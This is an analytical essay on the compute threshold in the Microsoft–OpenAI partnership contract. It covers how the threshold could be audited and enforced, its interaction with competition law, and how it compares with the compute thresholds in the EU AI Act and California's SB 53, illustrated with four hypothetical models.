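Researchers have designed stricter checks for governments that distrust one another. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records detailed enough to show which training run produced those weights, and inspectors would check snapshots from a sample of chips against the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

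A private auditor could use part of this. It could pick two copies of a model saved during training, repeat the training between them and check that the result roughly matches the later copy. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $700,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assume. A partnership of this size could afford that, but the auditor would need Microsoft's code and data.

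Measuring the training run is easier than establishing whether Microsoft used OpenAI's IP or was trying to develop AGI, which electricity readings can't show. To check for OpenAI's methods, somebody would have to compare Microsoft's training code with OpenAI's confidential research. Neither company would want the other's staff to do that, but an independent expert bound to secrecy towards both companies could.

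Software companies often prevent this problem with a "clean room", in which engineers who have never seen the licensed material build the independent product. Records of who had access to what then serve as evidence. Microsoft would find it hard to staff a clean room after so many years with access to OpenAI's technology. The people who compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's base model, at least, reportedly had technical information about OpenAI's models. OpenAI could reasonably ask how far that access went, although knowing a rival model's test results is different from copying its training methods.

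### Disputes and remedies

An engineer could settle a disagreement about the number of operations, just as buyers and sellers of companies often agree to send disputes over the accounts to an accountant, whose answer binds them both. Whether Microsoft was trying to develop AGI is a question of intent, so arbitrators or a judge would want to hear witnesses.

Both companies would probably prefer arbitration because it is private. Musk's lawsuit had already put their executives' emails and text messages on the public record, and a trial about training methods could expose more valuable information. If they chose arbitration, OpenAI could accuse Microsoft of a breach and the public might never hear of it, whoever won.

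The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which put the injured party where it would have been without the breach. OpenAI would have trouble proving its loss. If Microsoft trained a model with 30 percent more compute than the threshold allowed, OpenAI would have to show how much worse off it was competing with that model than with a hypothetical, slightly weaker one. Parties can avoid this argument by agreeing on a sum in advance, which American courts generally enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

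Damages would also cost Microsoft less than the amount it paid, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI. If a $4 billion payment raised OpenAI's value by the full amount, Microsoft would be about $3 billion worse off before tax.

OpenAI would get more from an injunction, a court order to stop the training or keep the model off the market. To make such an order easier to get, contracts often state that a breach would cause "irreparable harm". But OpenAI would have to learn about the run in time. A yearly audit could easily miss a 97-day run until it was over, so a duty to give notice before training would protect OpenAI better than a right to inspect records afterwards. Once the model exists, the nearest equivalent is an order to delete it. The FTC imposed that remedy in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face-recognition models on its users' pictures.

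Termination is the harshest remedy, but it is also the least believable threat because it would hurt both companies. Microsoft would lose models that it sells and builds into Copilot, and OpenAI would risk its relationship with a major investor, distributor and supplier of computing. A more proportionate term would suspend Microsoft's access to research IP until Microsoft was back below the threshold, without affecting the rest of the partnership. That would work only while Microsoft still wanted OpenAI's newest methods.

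### Changing the contract by consent

A serious dispute about compute would most likely end in a new agreement, because every formal remedy would hurt both companies. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement repeatedly. According to the CMA, the 2021 and 2023 versions each replaced the one before, and the 2023 version was to run for about eight years. So if a compute cap bound Microsoft when Suleyman arrived in March 2024, it was probably in the 2023 version or a separate agreement, even if the companies first agreed on it in 2019.

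Microsoft and OpenAI have also relaxed terms without replacing the contract. OpenAI once had to obtain all its computing from Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft instead accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity and granted waivers that let OpenAI build data centres with others, mainly for research and training. The CMA notes that these waivers made possible the Stargate project, a venture with initial plans to invest $100 billion. OpenAI could likewise waive the compute threshold for a single Microsoft model, perhaps in exchange for money or scarce chips, and neither company would have to announce it.

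How much a party will concede depends on what it needs at the time. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions". Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the limited partners' money, enough to block such decisions alone, and one of its executives testified that these rights covered the restructuring. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. This put Microsoft in a strong position to ask for an end to the ban on pursuing AGI, and the restructuring deal ended it. No public document shows which concessions the two companies traded for which.

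#### The dispute over Amazon

The events before the April 2026 amendment show how the companies handled a reported conflict over another term. According to BTW Media, Amazon agreed on 27 February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion when certain conditions were met. Amazon's cloud business also became the exclusive outside provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that build and run AI agents.

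Under the October 2025 terms, API products that OpenAI developed with third parties had to run on Azure, while other products could run on any cloud. An API is a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. In their joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI called Azure the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. OpenAI could use the word "stateless", which was not in the October announcement, to argue that a system with memory, such as one that runs agents, fell outside Azure's exclusive rights. The companies also described collaborations like the one with Amazon as "always contemplated" under the agreements.

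Microsoft was apparently more concerned in private. *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026) relays a Financial Times (FT) report of 18 March that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI. Its executives reportedly thought that offering Frontier through Amazon would violate the spirit of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. The FT also reported talks to avoid litigation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and BTW Media found no lawsuit on record.

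Forty days after that report, the companies announced the April amendment, which opened all of OpenAI's products to other clouds. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for the end of its revenue-share payments to OpenAI. The news site index.vn concludes that the new terms removed the possibility of a suit over Amazon. The timing supports that conclusion, but neither company has confirmed that the threat of a suit led to the amendment.

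In October the companies had said that Azure's exclusive rights over APIs would last until AGI, but those rights lasted six months. A compute threshold is no more durable, and its wording is at least as open to dispute as "API products" was. Microsoft could claim that a model was not an attempt at AGI, much as OpenAI could claim that Frontier was not the kind of API the contract meant.

#### Outsiders

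People outside the two companies normally can't enforce the threshold or stop its removal. Courts let outsiders sue to enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them rights, and large commercial contracts usually rule this out expressly. Someone who valued the threshold because it slowed the race to AGI would have no claim if OpenAI waived it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's charitable foundation, could ask whether the waiver served the foundation's mission, but that power over OpenAI wouldn't let them enforce Microsoft's promise.

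Outsiders may not know that the threshold has changed. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported that OpenAI submitted its listing documents to US regulators on 8 June 2026. Because the filing was confidential, officials may have learned more about the contract than investors have. They review such filings to check disclosure, and would have no reason to enforce a private limit on Microsoft's research.

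### Competition law and a rival's research

Competition authorities are an exception, because they can challenge a term that both parties want to keep. Two rivals that simply agree not to compete break the law in the United States and Europe. The law is more lenient toward a restriction that is part of a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary for it.

OpenAI could argue that it would not have shared its methods with a company of Microsoft's size without some protection, so the restriction made possible a licence that brought its models to far more customers. Microsoft was also a weak competitor when the partnership began. Under their 2017 licensing guidelines, the US Justice Department and the FTC consider whether the parties would have competed without the licence. Kevin Scott's 2019 email about how far Microsoft trailed Google suggests that they might not have at that point.

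The argument against the restriction grew stronger as Microsoft became able to compete. In March 2024 it hired Suleyman and acquired assets from his company Inflection, which had trained its own large models. FTC staff reported that at least one company in their study expected only a few developers to move beyond the best existing models. If so few can compete, a promise by one of the richest to stay out until 2030 could do real harm. OpenAI could also have protected its secrets with a narrower term, such as the October 2025 condition, which covers only models built with OpenAI's IP. However, that condition may not have been enough to secure the deal in 2019 or 2023.

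European law distinguished between these two kinds of restriction while the old terms were in force. A 2014 EU regulation automatically exempted many technology licences from the ban on anticompetitive agreements. The exemption did not cover terms that limited a licensee's own research and development, unless they were indispensable for keeping the licensed know-how from third parties. A ban on Microsoft's independent AGI research and a cap on every model it trains both look like such terms. Falling outside the exemption would not have made them illegal, but the companies would have had to justify each one individually. A limit on what Microsoft does with OpenAI's methods is easier to defend, because Microsoft could not lawfully use those methods at all without a licence.

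It is also uncertain how much competition the restrictions prevented. FTC staff describe a meeting where executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a partner. If that company was Microsoft, it might have lagged behind OpenAI for some years even without a contractual limit.

#### The American and British reviews

Neither the FTC staff nor the CMA mentioned a cap on Microsoft's own models in what they published about the partnership's terms. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over all their agreements, and the companies supplied information through September 2024, when the cap was reportedly in force. If the cap was in the contract, the FTC staff probably had it. But they were looking mainly at restrictions on AI developers, such as requirements to buy computing from one cloud company, and they anonymised or removed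 much of the evidence. The FTC staff's report is not a legal assessment, and *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, calls the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

The staff warn that cloud companies could use technical information from their partners to build competing products, and they quote an internal document on the risk of "cloning" a partner's research. This concern gives OpenAI an argument for the cap, because a compute limit makes such copying less useful.

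The report also quotes Nadella as saying in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation" and could do alone what the companies had been doing together. This seems to conflict with a cap, since a strict one would have made that difficult. But without OpenAI there might be nobody left to enforce the cap, and Nadella was also trying to reassure customers during the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

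The CMA's silence is easier to explain, because it had to decide whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and a restriction on Microsoft has little bearing on that. In March 2025 it found a "high degree of material influence" but not control, so it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. The published decision also has gaps in its description of restrictions on the use of OpenAI's IP, and a compute limit could be in one of them.

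One of the CMA's original concerns was that the partnership might weaken competition between Microsoft and OpenAI in developing models. If the CMA had gone further, the contract's cap on the size of Microsoft's models would have been important, direct evidence on that point.

### Other conditions in private licences

No other compute condition of this kind is widely known. In their account of the Anthropic partnerships, the FTC staff describe no compute limit on Amazon's or Google's models. This is only weak evidence that such terms are rare, because companies seldom publish these contracts and the staff left out confidential details. Better-known licences restrict competitors in other ways.

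| Condition | Trigger | Who can observe it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 condition | Compute, OpenAI's IP and the aim of AGI | Mostly Microsoft | Probably a ceiling |
| OpenAI's terms of use | Using outputs to develop a competing model | OpenAI, in part, through account activity | Breach of the terms; OpenAI may close the account |
| Llama 2 licence | More than 700 million monthly users | Often the public | Licensee must ask Meta for permission |

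OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and other developers have similar rules. The ban applies to competing models of any size. OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns in a customer's requests and close the account without an auditor or a court. It has much less power over outputs that have already left its systems, especially when the company using them is abroad.

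Meta released Llama 2, a model with downloadable weights, in July 2023. Its licence requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to request permission, which Meta may refuse. This excludes the largest technology companies without naming them. User numbers are easier to check than compute, because large companies often publish them to impress investors. The licence counts users only in the month before the release, so a company that grows past 700 million later keeps its rights to Llama 2.

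Unlike a compute threshold, which measures the size of the model, the trigger in Meta's licence measures the size of the company using it. Meta could use a simple count of users because it wanted to keep its model away from a few very large companies altogether. OpenAI had already given Microsoft, one of those companies, access to its models, and needed a term that restricted only some of what Microsoft did with that access.

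Standard terms also matter less between close partners, who can negotiate exceptions. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. OpenAI's public terms forbid ordinary customers from doing this if their models compete with OpenAI's. If Microsoft had the right to train its models on OpenAI's outputs, a compute limit would have restrained it less.

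## The contract and the laws side by side

Under the October 2025 condition, as under the European and Californian thresholds, different rules apply once a developer's computation passes a set amount. The table compares the three. "Unknown" means that neither company has published the term and no reporter is known to have described it.

| | October 2025 condition | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
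|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unknown | To find models that may pose systemic risk | To make developers of the largest models disclose how they handle catastrophic risk |
| What is counted | Unknown; cluster size or total operations | Training FLOP, including post-training | Integer and floating-point operations, including post-training |
| Number | Unknown; "significantly larger" than the systems behind leading models of October 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
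| Who is covered | Microsoft, if it uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | Any provider that puts such a model on the EU market | Any developer that starts to train such a model |
| Consequence | Unknown; probably a ceiling | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | Duties to publish reports and disclose incidents; a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
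| Who checks | Unknown | The provider estimates; the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | The developer estimates; a state office receives incident reports |
| Who may enforce | Presumably OpenAI; court or arbitrator unknown | The Commission alone | The attorney general, with fines for large developers only |
| How it changes | By agreement of both companies; any built-in schedule unknown | The Commission amends it | The legislature amends it |
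| When it ends | When AGI is declared; survival past April 2026 unknown | No end date | No end date |

Of the points compared here, Microsoft and OpenAI's announcement fully specifies only who is covered, and even that leaves hard cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, by contrast, explains how European providers can comply. They can follow an approved code of practice or show that another method is adequate.

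### Four invented models

Suppose Microsoft trains four models and offers them in Europe and California. We treat each as if it were Microsoft's only large model, and assume that the October 2025 terms still apply and nobody has declared AGI. The contract's compute threshold is unknown, so we use 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the illustrative leading training run of October 2025.

- A takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from scratch, with Microsoft's own methods.
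- B takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch, without any of OpenAI's IP.
- C takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses OpenAI's confidential methods, with the stated aim of developing AGI.
- D is an OpenAI model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Microsoft fine-tunes its licensed weights with another 2 × 10²⁴.

| Model | EU | California | Contract as a ceiling | Contract as a floor | Contract as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
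| A | Basic duties | Not covered | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| B | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| C | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with the extra duties | Allowed | Breach | No duty yet |
| D | OpenAI remains the provider | Microsoft not covered | Allowed | Breach if the aim is AGI | No duty yet |

#### Model A

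Training A took 50 times the compute at which the European Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose, so Microsoft has the basic duties of documentation and copyright policy. It took only half the compute that leads to a presumption of systemic risk. Microsoft still has to track A's compute, because the Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor compute throughout a model's life. Slightly more than another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, even after release, would take A over that threshold. A's compute is a twentieth of California's threshold.

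The contract does not apply to A because Microsoft used its own methods. If Microsoft had used OpenAI's methods and aimed at AGI, a ceiling would still allow A, but a floor would forbid it. This is another reason to doubt the floor reading, since developers normally test a method on small models before using it in a large run, and a floor would make Microsoft skip that step.

#### Model B

B is at four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one. Microsoft would have to estimate the compute before the main run and notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits (4.0 × 10²⁵) and explaining how it made the estimate.

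Microsoft could argue that B is not among the most advanced models. The Commission would consider test results and how far B's compute exceeds the threshold. It would not accept the argument that Microsoft had made B safe, because it treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that a model has none. Microsoft's case would probably be weak, because MAI-Base-2 took only slightly more compute than B, by the earlier estimate, and Suleyman says it roughly matches the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

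The October 2025 condition doesn't apply to B at any size, because Microsoft used none of OpenAI's IP. The cap that Fortune (2025) reported in the older contract could have forbidden B whatever methods Microsoft used, if it was low enough.

#### Model C

C is 30 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one. Microsoft would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. Because of its revenue, Microsoft would also be a large frontier developer in California and have to publish a safety framework.

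C meets every condition in the contract, since Microsoft uses OpenAI's methods, aims at AGI and trains the model before any declaration. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow it, and even a run three times as large. This result depends little on the assumed number. C would breach a ceiling of three times the leading run only if that run was smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s can complete in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. On the floor reading, C breaches the contract because it is too small, while on the trigger reading Microsoft owes OpenAI nothing yet.

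On its most likely reading, the contract therefore does not affect the model with the heaviest legal duties of the four. If Microsoft made C ten times larger, at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a ceiling would forbid the model, a floor would allow it, and a trigger would impose whatever duty the companies had agreed. The European and Californian duties would stay the same.

If the contract counts cluster size instead, whether Microsoft complies depends on how quickly it trains. Under a ceiling of, say, 300,000 H100s, Microsoft could train C on 100,000 of them in 87 days without a breach, but would break the contract if it trained the same model on 400,000 in 22 days. Both laws treat the two runs identically.

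Microsoft might also keep C for internal research. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market once a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it sells. If C were purely an experiment, the European duties might not apply yet. California's law and the contract would both apply from the training stage.

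#### Model D

Microsoft's fine-tuning adds 1 percent to the compute of the original model. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that this was the usual proportion and that, apart from one small robotics model, the highest they knew of was about 14 percent. In Europe, Microsoft would become the provider only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original compute, or 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Microsoft could neither find out nor estimate OpenAI's figure, a substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would apply, which is still more than Microsoft used. OpenAI therefore remains the provider and keeps the duties for a model with systemic risk.

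The result in California is similar. Training the fine-tuned model took 2.02 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but the number Microsoft contributed was only a fiftieth of the threshold.

Whether the contract's condition applies depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. If Microsoft wants to improve a feature in Copilot, the condition does not apply on any reading. The contract results in the table assume that Microsoft wants AGI. D is below 10²⁷ whether the parties count only Microsoft's share or the whole 2.02 × 10²⁶, so under that assumption a ceiling would allow it, a trigger would have no effect, and a floor would forbid it.

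### Duties and prohibitions

Both laws allow Microsoft to train C, or a model ten times its size, if it performs the duties that follow. A ceiling would forbid the larger model no matter how safe it was.

Heim and Koessler accept that some precautions may start automatically at a compute threshold, but they want developers to be able to drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Microsoft and OpenAI have announced no similar provision. Even if tests showed that a larger model was harmless, Microsoft would still need OpenAI's consent to exceed the ceiling, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to refuse.

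On the trigger reading, the contract would be much closer to the laws. Microsoft could train the larger model after taking some step, such as notifying OpenAI. But it would then be reporting its plans to a competitor, whereas the Commission doesn't compete with the companies that notify it.

### The source of the methods and the weights

If Microsoft trained C with its own methods, nothing would change in Europe or California, and the contractual limit would disappear.

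European law does distinguish between models by the source of their weights. If Microsoft uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total for B, to modify the OpenAI model behind D, that is a fifth of the original compute, so OpenAI remains the provider and Microsoft avoids the duties it had for B. The Commission uses a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would be harsher on companies that modify large models.

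Microsoft therefore has opposite incentives under the two sets of rules. Building a model from OpenAI's weights can spare Microsoft European duties, but it also brings the model under the contract if Microsoft is pursuing AGI.

### Public numbers and a secret one

The legal thresholds are public, so developers can plan training runs around them. Amending them can also be slow. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

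The compute threshold is a fixed proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which are the legal test. The Commission states that this term does not refer to a fixed level of capability, because the most advanced models keep improving. A provider whose model has fallen behind can use this to contest the presumption, so the Commission may have to consider more such requests the longer it leaves the threshold unchanged.

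The contract's thresholds were also described by comparison with the best models, but specifically those of "today", in October 2025. The companies could have meant a fixed number far above the largest systems at the time, or one that rises with them. Only they know which, so investors and rival developers can't work out when the condition would start to restrict Microsoft. The 2019 contract became public almost seven years later, and only because Musk sued.

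### The case that a private threshold serves public safety

Unlike the laws, a contractual ceiling could stop a run ten times the size of C before anyone had to show that the model was dangerous, and would apply even if Microsoft never released the model. The companies also announced the condition two months before California's law took effect and nine months before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

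Heim and Koessler argue more generally that outsiders can check how much compute a company used without learning how its models work, so compute could support verifiable commitments between companies, and even between states. A contract makes such a commitment stronger than a public pledge, because the other party can go to court or arbitration.

The companies' early statements are consistent with a safety motive. When Microsoft first invested, Fortune (2019) quoted Altman as saying it was "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely", and Nadella as promising to keep safety "front and center". If OpenAI meant this and was unsure how careful Microsoft would be, it had a non-commercial reason to limit what Microsoft could build with OpenAI's research.

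Private licences can contain real safety terms. The Commission's rules for open-source models allow licensors to restrict uses that would seriously endanger the public, if the restriction is proportionate, has objective criteria and does not unfairly target particular users. These rules are a sensible test of a private restriction's purpose, although they don't govern Microsoft's licence. The October 2025 condition does badly on the requirement not to target particular users unfairly, since the only company it names is one of OpenAI's main competitors.

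### The case that it serves only the parties

The best evidence for a purely commercial purpose is that a ceiling would forbid only models that contain OpenAI's trade secrets. Suppose Microsoft trains two equally capable models, each with ten times model C's compute, one with OpenAI's methods and the other with its own. Both pose much the same danger to the public, but the ceiling would forbid only the first.

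Other features of the condition fit the same explanation. It does not limit OpenAI's own models. It ends when AGI is declared, which is when someone worried about AGI would most want a limit. It replaced a ban that kept Microsoft out of OpenAI's central project altogether. The 2023 test for AGI, as quoted by Willison, concerned profits for early investors.

When the companies rewrote their agreement in April 2026, Microsoft said the purpose was to benefit "our customers and both companies" and did not mention safety. Its December 2026 white paper described AI development as a race that "is being run without rules". That would be an odd claim from a company bound by a contract it regarded as a safety rule for the same race. But the condition may have lapsed by then, and a company asking for new laws has reason to stress that there are none.

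It is hard to infer a motive from a summary of a contract term, as a neighbouring term shows. Since October 2025 OpenAI has been able to release models with downloadable weights if they "meet requisite capability criteria". The companies did not explain whether these criteria set a maximum capability. If they do, the maximum would keep dangerous models from being released irrevocably, but it would also protect Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's best models.

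### Motives and effects

On this evidence, OpenAI most likely wanted the thresholds to protect its lead, but a term written for commercial reasons can still serve people outside the two companies. If OpenAI's methods are more efficient than Microsoft's, a limit on using them could delay Microsoft's largest models, which people who think AI is advancing too fast would welcome.

The ceiling could also have the opposite effect. A company that expects to reach it has a reason to develop its own methods, which may add another independent developer to the race. Microsoft might also stop using OpenAI's confidential techniques for making models safer, if the contract treats them like any other research IP. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger, but both are probably small while the ceiling remains far above anything Microsoft trains.

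Commercial interests also influence public thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, also supported revising it. But the Commission must follow a public procedure to change its number, whereas OpenAI could waive Microsoft's limit in private.

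A private threshold designed for safety would need quite different terms. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI could both promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, regardless of whose methods they used, until an independent evaluator had tested their previous models. They could publish the threshold and let the evaluator report a breach. This promise would do more for the public than the October 2025 condition. But it would be harder to defend under competition law, because it would go well beyond protecting the research that OpenAI licenses. The companies would have to persuade the authorities that safety was the real reason.
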